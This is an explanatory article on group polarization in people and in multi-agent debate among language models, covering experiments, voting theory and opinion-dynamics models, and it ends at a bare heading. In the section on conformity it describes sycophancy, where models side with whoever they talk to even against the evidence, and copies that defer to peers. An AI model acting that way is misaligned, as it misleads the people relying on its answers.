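# Polarization and drift toward extreme positions when language models argue with each other

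## Group polarization and how language models are made to argue

Group polarization is the tendency of a group whose members already lean one way to lean further that way after discussing the matter. Social psychologists have documented it in people since the 1960s. Since 2023, researchers have also made language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue with one another. In a procedure called multi-agent debate, several instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds. Researchers first used it to make models more accurate on arithmetic and factual questions, but it can just as easily be run on questions about drug policy or euthanasia, which have no agreed correct answer. When a group of models changes its answer, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the group corrected one member's mistake, settled on an error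 that all of them share, or drifted to a more extreme position than the one it started from.

### Four things a discussion can do

In everyday use, "polarization" means at least two different outcomes, and people sometimes use it loosely for a third. Suppose four members of a group rate a proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), and they start at −1, 0, +1 and +2. Their average is +0.5, slightly in favour.

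| Outcome | Ratings | Average | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | −1, 0, +1, +2 | +0.5 | 3 |
| Shift to the extreme (group polarization) | 0, +1, +2, +3 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Divergence into camps | −2, −2, +3, +3 | +0.5 | 5 |
| Convergence to the middle | 0, 0, +1, +1 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Consensus on one side | +2, +2, +2, +2 | +2.0 | 0 |

A journalist who writes that a country is polarized means that its people's views have diverged. Divergence can leave the average view unchanged, and so can convergence to the middle, so a researcher who reports only averages cannot tell the two apart.

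The row for consensus on one side is troublesome because it also counts as group polarization by the usual definition, and its average moves further than in the shift to the extreme, yet nobody leaves the group's initial range of −1 to +2. Everybody adopts a position that one member held from the start, which copying alone can produce. In the shift to the extreme, one member finishes at +3, which is outside the initial range and requires something more than copying.

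### Experiments on people

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, studied how people advise an imaginary person who must choose between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one. In a typical dilemma, an engineer with a secure, modestly paid job receives an offer from a new company that may fail, and participants state the lowest chance of the company's survival at which they would tell him to accept. Stoner's participants accepted worse odds after a group discussion than they had alone. This "risky shift" surprised psychologists, who had expected groups to moderate their members. Later experimenters found dilemmas on which groups grew more cautious, and researchers shifted their attention from risk to the direction in which a group already leaned.

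Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni made that generalization in 1969. They studied about 140 male French secondary students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. Working alone, each student first rated statements about General de Gaulle or about Americans on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The students then discussed the statements in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and afterwards rated them alone again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that average attitudes to de Gaulle went from 0.90 to 1.18, and those to Americans from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift remained in the individual ratings taken after the discussion, so the students had not merely gone along with a group decision. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) repeats this design with language models as participants.

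These shifts are a quarter of a scale point and half a scale point, and neither group came near the end of the scale. In this literature, "more extreme" nearly always means slightly further from the midpoint.

The legal scholar Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, called group polarization a "striking empirical regularity". Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, put the number of confirming studies at more than 200, but added that all members must start with the same inclination. Two decades earlier, Lamm and colleagues had similarly found the effect only where most members began on one side, and they thought it misleading to speak of a general shift toward extremes.

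Lamm and colleagues also suspected that much of the effect came from a minority giving way to the majority. Suppose four people stand at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, and discussion moves only the dissenter, from −2 to 0. The group average rises from +1.5 to +2, so the group has polarized. But the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2, and nobody holds a stronger view than before. Lamm and colleagues did not think this explained everything, because one experiment in their review, by David Myers and George Bishop, found that individuals also became more extreme.

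Group composition also explains how shifts within groups can move them further apart. Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* describes an experiment in Colorado on issues such as a climate treaty and affirmative action. After discussion, liberals favoured the treaty more strongly, while conservatives went from slightly negative to strongly opposed. Each side showed ordinary group polarization, which widened the gap between them.

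### Why people shift

Psychologists have mostly explained group polarization in two ways. According to the persuasive-arguments account, each person knows only some of the arguments on an issue. Suppose four members each know two arguments for a proposal and one against. If they all know the same argument against, but the arguments in favour are all different, each member leaves the discussion with eight arguments for and one against. Everyone then has better grounds for the side they already preferred. On this account, the shift depends on members hearing arguments that are new to them, so a group whose members all know the same arguments should not shift.

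The social-comparison account explains polarization by how people want to appear. In discussion, members discover that others share their view more than they had supposed. Someone who thought she was unusually committed finds that she is only average, so she takes a slightly more extreme position to stand out again. Brauer and colleagues quote Roger Brown's formula that virtue means being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". When several members shift their positions in this way at once, the group's average becomes more extreme.

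Both explanations have direct evidence. People shift when they hear new arguments without learning what anyone else thinks, and they also shift when they see how others answered without hearing any arguments. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison starts the shift and arguments only help it along. The reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, maintained that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

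Most experiments could not decide between the social-comparison and persuasive-arguments accounts, because both predict the same shift in a group that leans one way. Their predictions differ when a group splits into two camps of similar size. Comparison within each camp should push the camps further apart, while exchanging arguments should bring them closer, since each camp hears arguments it had been missing. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this sort with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved strongly towards each other, and the ordinary polarization effect was present but relatively small. This favours the persuasive-arguments account for split groups, but it doesn't show that comparison has no effect in groups that agree. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 analysis of the accumulated studies found substantial evidence for both accounts.

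Some findings fit neither account. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, had groups of three American football fans discuss online how much of a $7 charity bonus to bet on a game. The bet concerned the "spread", the margin by which bookmakers expected the favourite to win, and all three members of a group had already picked the same side. Both accounts should predict a shift in every such group, or at least no difference between backers of the favourite and backers of the underdog. In the 160 groups that reached agreement, backers of the favourite raised their average bet by $1.44, while backers of the underdog raised theirs by $0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

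The researchers explain the shift by how a majority forms. Fans find it easier to argue about who will win than about the margin. In a group backing the favourite, the two highest bettors are similarly confident that it will win, because confidence rises more and more slowly as bets go up. So if the initial bets are $1, $3 and $5, the members at $3 and $5 agree first and settle on $4, and the third joins them. The average rises from $3 to $4 even if nobody hears a new argument or wants to stand out. Underdog backers disagree about whether their team will win outright or only lose narrowly, so their two highest bettors have no such advantage in forming a majority. The theory also correctly predicted larger shifts among favourite backers when the initial bets were further apart ($1.82 against $0.92), and when all three members could talk to each other instead of passing messages through the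 middle one ($2.10 against $1.07). The evidence comes from one task with small stakes, and it is unclear how far the theory extends to political or moral discussion.

Brauer and colleagues found a cause that neither account includes. They arranged short one-to-one exchanges within 35 groups of four students so that how often a person stated a view varied independently of how often they heard others on the same issue. Stating a view more often made it more extreme, by about 0.09 points per repetition on a 29-point scale. Hearing others more often had no reliable effect, although hearing from more people may have had one. Repetition had a larger effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. The effect is small, but in multi-agent debate, models mostly restate their own answers and quote each other's.

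### The debate procedure

The procedure that most later experiments adapt comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran it on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three copies and two rounds. It goes as follows:

1. Each copy receives the question by itself and writes an answer with its reasoning.
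2. A program pastes the other copies' answers into a new message to each copy, with an instruction to take them into account and give an updated answer.
3. Each copy writes a revised answer. The program can then circulate the revised answers and ask again, for as many rounds as the experimenter has chosen.
4. The experimenter takes the answer on which the copies agree. Agreement is common but nothing guarantees it, so an experiment also needs a fallback such as a majority vote.

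One of their examples shows how a copy can revise its answer. The copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy made an algebra mistake and answered 225, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy reworked the problem and got 560, which was also wrong. In the next exchange, it said it agreed with the other copy and gave 595. It showed no new calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it had found its mistake or just deferred.

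Du and colleagues reported that groups of debating copies of a model were more accurate than a single copy on all their tasks. They also saw groups converge on wrong answers and then confidently affirm them.

The term "debate" has an older use in AI safety, which Du and colleagues distinguish from their own. In a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, AI systems argue before a human judge. In the procedure above, the debaters produce the verdict themselves, without a judge.

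Experimenters can change nearly every part of a debate between models. Du and colleagues varied the number of copies and rounds, and tried a mixed group (ChatGPT with Google's Bard) in place of copies of a single model. They assigned roles such as professor, doctor and mathematician. With larger groups, they gave each copy a summary of the others' answers instead of the full texts. They also varied the wording of the instructions, and prompts that made copies more "stubborn" about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Other researchers arrange the members in a network, so that each reads only what its neighbours write. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out that simulations which give their members personality traits have mostly used them as background detail, without comparing one mix of personalities with another.

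Experimenters can also choose whether group members share their reasons or only their verdicts. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that most computer simulations of how opinions spread represent an opinion as a bare value and involve no reasons. Language models can exchange both reasons and verdicts, which in principle lets an experimenter separate the effect of an argument from the effect of how many members hold a view.

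### Conformity, sycophancy and what may carry over from people

Conformity is changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. This can be sensible, as when you recheck a sum because three competent people who worked separately all disagree with you. Sycophancy is narrower. It is a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, even against the evidence. The two are easy to confuse in multi-agent debate because each model receives the other members' answers in a user message, so a habit of going along with users can look like a habit of going along with peers. Du and colleagues found their copies "agreeable" and suggested that the cause might be training models to follow instructions and to produce replies that people rate highly. This was a guess about one model in 2023, and it may not hold for models trained differently since then.

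The explanations for polarization in human groups apply only partly to language models. Copies of one model have learned from the same text and draw on much the same arguments, so under the persuasive-arguments account they should have little new to tell each other. Random variation in their outputs does produce some differences. Du and colleagues saw copies give varied answers when the model was uncertain, but when all copies gave the same answer, it was very hard to persuade a single copy to change it. However, copies of one model will often start on the same side of a moral or political question, which is the condition under which human groups shift toward more extreme positions.

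Social comparison seems an even weaker explanation. A copy of a model has no reputation among its peers and, in the standard setup, no contact with them outside the conversation. But it was trained on a great deal of writing by people who cared how they looked to others, so a model playing a committed partisan might reproduce the one-upmanship as well as the opinions.

The minority effect that Lamm and colleagues described requires much less, since it occurs whenever dissenters give way. Agreeable models could therefore shift the group's average and reach an impressive-looking consensus without any member moving beyond the initial range of positions.

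## Theory: when discussion adds anything to a vote

The simplest way to combine several answers is to take a majority vote without discussion. Suppose five members of a group answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If the same five members discuss the question first and end up right 80% of the time, they have done better than any of them would alone, but worse than if they had voted without discussing it.

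Voting can also lower accuracy. When each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

### Voting and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns an odd number of members choosing between two options. If members err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority is more accurate than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero instead.

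*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a lower bound on the majority's accuracy. With N members of accuracy p above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For members who are right 70% of the time, the bound is only 33% in a group of five, far below the true 84%, but it rises to 99.97% in a group of 101.

With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other option. Suppose there are four options, and each member picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A vote of five members, with ties broken at random, is then right about 51% of the time. But if the members who are wrong all pick the same wrong option, the figure drops to 32%.

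Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. Random sampling makes their answers vary, but they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which averages 70%. A majority of five is then right 99% of the time on the easier questions and about 1% of the time on the harder ones. Overall the vote scores 75%, instead of the 84% it would score if errors were independent, and a thousand copies would still score 75%. If the copies made exactly the same errors, the vote would score 70%, the same as one copy.

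*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' answers. In the example above, ρ is about 0.57, so five copies are equivalent to about 1.5 independent voters, and adding more copies can never raise that number above about 1.75. The formula comes from an upper bound on the vote's error. That bound is too loose to predict a small group's score, but the formula shows how quickly extra copies stop helping.

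### Debate as a martingale

Choi and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the debate and how much from the vote at the end. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers compared an immediate vote with one taken after two to five rounds of debate. On average, debate beat a single copy but not the immediate vote. Across seven benchmarks, single copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, averaged 72%, the best of several debate arrangements 74%, and the immediate vote 77%. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

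They explain this with a model in which each member keeps a tally for every possible answer. If a member's tallies are 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 2/3. To answer, the member draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about probabilities, with its tallies as the parameters. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over both steps, it gives the right answer 2/3 of the time. After reading the group's answers, it adds one to the matching tally for each.

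Suppose a member with tallies (2, 1), and so a belief of 2/3, reads one answer from an identical peer. With probability 2/3 the peer is right, the tallies become (3, 1), and the belief rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the peer is wrong, the tallies become (2, 2), and the belief falls to 1/2. The expected belief is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

To prove this in general, let a be the tally of the right answer and S the total, so that the belief is p = a/S. The member reads n answers, and on average np of them are right. Its expected new belief is therefore (a + np) / (S + n), which equals p because a = pS. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value equals its present value. Belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it does not change.

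The proof needs a symmetry condition, which is that each member's belief must equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet the condition, because they start with the same tallies and add the same counts. If copies read only their neighbours, they see different answers and their beliefs may diverge. Mixed groups can break the condition too. Suppose a strong member has tallies (3, 1), a weak one has (1, 3), and each reads both answers. The strong member's expected belief drops from 75% to 67%, while the weak one's rises from 25% to 33%. Their average stays at 50%. Choi and colleagues show that this average is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all members' tallies have the same total.

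None of this stops a group from agreeing more. Here is what the model predicts for five copies that all start with tallies (2, 1) and read all five answers:

| | Before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| A given member is right | 67% | 67% |
| All five members agree | 14% | 20% |
| The majority is right | 79% | 76% |

Each member is as accurate as before, but the vote is slightly less accurate because all five have read the same answers and are now more likely to be right or wrong together. Further rounds reduce the vote's accuracy further, by less each time. If the group always ended up unanimous, the vote would be right exactly as often as one member, so discussion would have removed the entire gain from voting. For members who start below 50%, this is an improvement, because voting made the group less accurate than one member. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weak evidence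 that the answer is right.

The theorem is about members' beliefs and does not directly cover the final vote. Choi and colleagues tested it by tracking the average accuracy of debating copies over five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. This is fair for most benchmarks. Qwen's average on medical exam questions, for example, stayed at 80% throughout. On formal logic, however, its average fell in every round, from 49% to 40%. A martingale can move far from its starting point on one question, but over 126 questions the rises and falls should mostly cancel, so this looks like a real drift towards error.

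It is also unclear which score the averages should be compared with. Single Qwen copies scored 81% on the arithmetic benchmark, but debating copies averaged 54% in round 1 and then stayed near 49%. If 81% is the right starting point, the largest drop came before the scores leveled off. That drop may have had little to do with persuasion, since a longer prompt or a cut-off reply could also lower the score.

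A more direct test, on formal logic, fit the theory better. Choi and colleagues took the average accuracy in one round, ran the next round five times, and compared the averages. In six such comparisons, they differed by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The theorem isn't guaranteed to hold when each copy reads only some of its peers' responses, as in these debates, so the martingale seems to be a decent approximation even outside its strict conditions.

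### When an argument counts for more than a vote

In the tally model, a careful derivation and a lucky guess have the same effect on whoever reads them. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction and reaches the opposite conclusion, that debate can beat the majority vote. In its model, each member's answer depends on a hidden "latent concept", roughly the way that member has understood the question. Only one concept is true. After reading its peers' answers, a member uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which concept is true, based on how likely those answers would be under each one.

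For example, suppose members can read a word problem as being about simple or compound interest, and compound interest is correct. One member initially thinks the simple reading is twice as likely as the compound one. Two peers post bare answers that are each twice as likely to come from someone with the simple reading. A third posts a derivation that is ten times as likely to come from someone with the compound reading. The odds in favour of compound interest go from 1:2 to 10:8, so the member's belief in the correct reading rises from 33% to 56%, even though two of the three peers favoured the simple reading.

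Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the two theories side by side. By their account, Hu and colleagues' result rests on three conditions:

1. Once the concept is fixed, a member's next answer doesn't depend on the wording of the question or on what anyone has said before.
2. At least one of the first answers is a "correct seed", meaning that it fits the true concept better than any rival.
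3. Some further conditions hold, which Yoa and colleagues describe only as mild regularity conditions.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a group with a correct seed has higher expected accuracy in the next round than a group without one. This is consistent with the martingale, because in the tally model, too, reading a right answer raises an agent's belief in that answer. The two models differ on what an agent can learn from a peer's answer. In the tally model, the answer is a random draw from a belief just like the agent's own, so on average the agent learns nothing from it. Hu and colleagues instead treat it as information about a truth outside the group, and a good argument provides more of that information than an answer alone.

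Yoa and colleagues conclude that the theories are compatible because each describes a different situation. That seems right, but in practice you can't check the seed condition without knowing the answer. The same arithmetic would also amplify a wrong derivation that looked ten times as convincing. The first condition brings back the independence problem from voting. If two peers repeat a mistake that both learned from the same text, the update counts it as two pieces of evidence.

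Debate among copies of one language model is probably closer to the tally model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies judge whether a text supported a claim and found that their second-round arguments added little new. Across six benchmarks, the panel scored from 4.4 points below a single judge to 8.5 points above it, but the single judge was a different variant of the model, so these differences don't isolate the effect of debate.

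Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu reached a related theoretical result in 2024. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues summarize it in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026): a debate among members who lack diversity soon settles on the majority view it began with. Choi and colleagues, who also discuss the work, note that this happens even when the majority view is a common misconception.

If five independent members are each right 70% of the time and all adopt the initial majority's answer, each member's accuracy rises to 84%. Under the martingale, it would stay at 70%. But the group's vote was already right 84% of the time, so here too the discussion adds nothing to it. Estornell and Liu's remedy was to remove redundant answers during the debate.

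### Confidence, diverse starts and training

Discussion can improve on the vote only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, or if more right answers enter the discussion. To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in a copy's answer for the remaining rounds whenever it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy reached 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for the immediate vote. They also tried replacing the answer key with the majority's answer, having copies either keep an answer that matched it or sometimes switch to it. These rules averaged 75% to 76%, better than ordinary debate but below the vote.

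Confidence is a more promising signal. Suppose the member with tallies (2, 1) adds 2 to a tally when a peer gives that answer confidently and 1 when it doesn't. The member's expected belief rises from 67% to 70% if the peer is confident exactly when it is right, falls to 63% if the peer is confident exactly when it is wrong, and stays at 67% if the peer is always confident. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that when more confident answers are more likely to be right, identical copies that all read each other drift towards the right answer on average.

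Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded copies of their model during training for giving high confidence scores to right answers and low ones to wrong answers. They also rewarded the copies for using their peers' scores to reach the right answer.

Their second change was to sample ten starting answers and pick five that included as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without this selection, five copies of Qwen produced only 1.45 distinct answers on average, so in many debates all five began in agreement.

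The table gives percent accuracy on formal logic, the full MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The control copies learned to pick the best answer from a discussion, without a reward for stating confidence well.

| Model and test | Vote | Ordinary debate | Diverse start | Trained confidence | Diverse start and confidence | Diverse start and control training |
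|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formal logic | 54.8 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, full MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama, formal logic | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama, full MMLU | 71.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

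Both changes usually help, but comparing them with the vote overstates the benefit of the confidence method, because its copies had extra training. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and the difference there is 0.2 to 1.7 points. On the other benchmarks, the difference ranges from about zero to 5 points. For Llama on GPQA, nearly all of the six-point improvement over the vote also appears with the control training.

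On the full MMLU, debates that started from diverse answers did worse than the vote for both models. One likely reason is that picking varied answers dilutes a correct majority. If eight of ten sampled answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the method picks three right answers and both wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. The proof that diversity helps assumes the point in question, that more distinct starting answers never lower the chance of success. In ordinary debates, the number of distinct starting answers predicted how much a debate would help only very weakly, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

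The usefulness of confidence may depend on how you measure it. Ji found that a judge's reported confidence was only weakly related to whether the judge was right. Yoa and colleagues instead used the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answer. In tests with Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini on competition mathematics, answers whose least likely word had a probability of at least 99% were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 50%.

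They used this to decide when to hold a discussion. One copy, the leader, answers alone and consults its peers, one at a time, only if its answer looks uncertain. With Gemini, this method scored 87.2% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for a debate among three copies. The lead over the vote is four problems, so the more convincing advantage is that the method generated about a fifth as much text as the vote and less than a tenth as much as the debate.

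Liu and colleagues extend the tally model to account for the quality of the discussion. They add "private critique", a member's own assessment of the arguments it has read. Suppose the member with tallies (2, 1) reads one peer's answer, and its critique adds one more unit of belief. If the critique puts 0.8 of that unit on the right answer, rather than the 0.67 implied by the member's existing belief, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 66.7% to 69.3%. A critique that only repeats the existing belief does not change the expected belief.

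In this model, even consistently good critique has diminishing returns. The tallies keep growing, so each new critique matters less, and the guaranteed improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the members become more alike as they read increasingly similar material, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to rise early and then fall, and they saw this on three of their four mathematics benchmarks.

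To improve critique, they trained a model on its own disagreements. The model attempts a problem several times and then sees two of its attempts. In the best-performing version, these give its most common and second most common answers. The model then gives a final answer and earns a reward if it is right. They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same models, using five copies and one round of debate. Averaged over the four benchmarks, debate with Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.6 points below the vote after ordinary training and 4.9 points above the vote after the new training. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, debate's advantage over the vote rose from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

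These are the largest gains over a vote in any of the 2026 papers, but they come mostly from small competition sets, two of which have 30 problems each. On the 500-problem benchmark, debate beat the vote by 0.2 points for the 8B model and lost to it by 1.1 points for the 4B model. This training, like Zhu and colleagues' confidence training, also requires known correct answers to assign rewards. Value questions, such as those about euthanasia or drug policy, have no answer key, so models can't be trained on them directly this way, and it is unclear whether better critique of mathematics carries over to them.

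## Theory: how a group can end beyond where its members began

In the tally model, belief is a martingale, so discussion does not change a member's expected belief. In older theories of group opinion, members average their views, so nobody can end up with a more extreme opinion than the most extreme one at the start. Groups of people and of language models sometimes end outside that initial range, so they must be doing something besides averaging. Members may be combining evidence that each held separately, which can justify a stronger view than any of them started with. They may also be repeating one argument to each other. Language models may also be drifting toward a view that their training made more likely.

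### Why averaging stays inside the initial range

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the basic averaging rule in 1974. In each round, every member replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + wᵢ₃x₃(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of member i in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j. The weights are never negative, and each member's weights add up to 1.

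In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness. In their rule, each member mixes the weighted average with the opinion it started from:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ × (weighted average) + (1 − λ) × xᵢ(0)

With λ = 1 this is DeGroot's rule, and with λ = 0 nobody ever moves.

Suppose three members estimate the chance that a policy will work at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Each gives a weight of one half to its own estimate and one quarter to each of the others. In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, λ is set to 0.5.

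| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| DeGroot, one round | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.633 |
| DeGroot, many rounds | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, many rounds | 0.557 | 0.614 | 0.729 | 0.633 |

A weighted average of numbers between 0.5 and 0.8 is in the same range, so opinions that start there stay there however many rounds of averaging follow. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also includes the starting opinions in each average, but these are in the range too. When an opinion has several parts, such as a probability for each of five diagnoses, the range becomes the convex hull of the starting opinions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

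The group's average can still move if the weights are unequal. If A and B defer completely to C, and C ignores them, everyone ends at 0.8. The average rises from 0.63 but stays within the initial range.

*Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* (Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, 2004) simulates one reason for such unequal weights. Each member has an opinion between −1 and +1 and a level of uncertainty, and less certain members give more weight to distant opinions. When an unsure moderate (opinion 0, uncertainty 1.2) meets a nearly certain extremist (opinion +1, uncertainty 0.05), the moderate moves to 0.33 and its uncertainty drops to 0.82, while the extremist doesn't move. In one simulation, a single extremist of this kind won over all ten moderates. When the extremist's uncertainty was 0.4 and the moderates' was 0.6, the group settled near its average instead. The paper cites experiments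 on people in which groups shifted only if their more extreme members were also more certain.

Some groups of language models seem to follow these averaging rules. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports 20-round discussions, each among copies of one model, and converts the messages into numbers. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule described all the models well except Mistral Large, and DeGroot's simpler rule also suited Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3.

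If a group follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, its result is a weighted average of its members' starting opinions, as *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) points out. In the example above, A's final opinion is 5/7 of its own starting opinion plus 1/7 of each of the others'. The discussion only sets the weights, so it works like a weighted vote.

### Warranted and unwarranted extremity

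Averaging is a poor rule for members who have different evidence. Suppose three doctors each see a different test result for the same patient. Before the tests, illness and health were equally likely, and each result on its own makes illness 70% likely, or odds of 7 to 3. If the tests err independently, the odds multiply to give 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 343/27, or a probability of about 93%. After sharing their results, all three doctors should therefore be more confident of illness than any of them was before. If all three had read the same test result, they would have no new evidence to share and should stay at 70%.

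The doctors may also share only some of their clues. Suppose each has two equally strong clues, one that all three know and one that nobody else knows. The group then has four different clues, which together support a probability of 0.84.

| What the three members know | What they should believe | Averaging gives | Multiplying the odds gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent results | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
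| One shared clue, plus one private clue each | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| The same result | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

A move beyond the initial range is warranted if the group's combined evidence supports it, but not if members count the same evidence several times or leave out evidence that points the other way. The final opinion can be 0.93 in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing where each member's evidence came from.

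The starting odds matter as well. If 70% of the clinic's patients have the illness and nobody has seen a test result, three doctors who say 0.7 are only repeating the base rate.

Copies of a language model can have independent evidence if each is given different documents. Even copies with identical evidence may have good reason to become more confident, because one might derive an implication that the others had not. The rule that they should stay at 0.7 assumes that each copy has already drawn every conclusion its evidence allows, which real models do not do.

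On factual questions, you can check a group's confidence against the answers. If it reports 93% confidence on many questions, it should be right on about 93% of them. You can't do this for value questions, but you can still check whether members raised considerations that were new to the others or only agreed more forcefully.

### When members share only part of what they know

Assaad and colleagues built a simulation framework, NormAN (Normative Argument Exchange across Networks), to study groups whose members reason well about evidence. Each run starts with a claim that is true or false, such as that a patient has lung cancer. The program then uses a Bayesian network, which specifies how likely each fact is given the others, to generate evidence such as an X-ray result or whether the patient smokes. Every member knows the Bayesian network but has only some of the evidence. Members pass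 single pieces of evidence to their neighbours, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and ignore anything they have already heard.

These members can polarize without making a mistake. When a claim is true, there is usually more or stronger evidence for it than against it, so members tend to lean the right way from the start and lean further once they pool what they know. Suppose there are six equally strong clues, four for the claim and two against, and each of six members has one. Four members start out giving the claim a probability of 0.7 and two give it 0.3, for an average of 0.57. Once they share all the clues, two of those in favour cancel the two against, and the remaining two support a probability of 0.84. All six members are then justified in holding a probability above 0.7, the highest that any of them started with.

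Assaad and colleagues ran 800 simulations with a network that was symmetric between arguments for and against. Groups that leaned one way after receiving their first evidence usually ended further in that direction. Averaging could not have produced this, because it leaves two members who already agree where they are.

The results changed when members chose what to share. In another set of runs, 50 members each began with one piece of evidence and could all talk to each other. When they shared evidence at random, or mostly passed on what they had heard most recently, they eventually reached the same belief. When each member instead shared only the evidence it found most convincing for its current side, the group split. Members on each side kept repeating their best argument, which their listeners already knew, and weaker evidence never came up.

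Selective sharing can also push a group too far in one direction. Suppose three members each know one argument for a proposal, which doubles the odds in its favour, and one against, which cuts them by a third. All six arguments are different, and the starting odds are even. Each member therefore starts the discussion at odds of 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57. If they share everything, they reach 0.70. If they share only their arguments in favour, each member has three arguments for and only its own argument against, and reaches 0.84. Nobody has counted anything twice or said anything false, but the group is more confident than the six arguments together justify.

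A more careful member who heard only arguments in favour might ask what their peers were leaving out. NormAN's members update on the evidence itself and ignore how a peer chose it. A debate prompt that tells each model to defend its position would encourage the same one-sided selection of arguments. NormAN's members avoid double-counting by recognizing arguments they have already heard, but language models may lack this skill and count three paraphrases of one argument as three separate arguments.

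### Anchors

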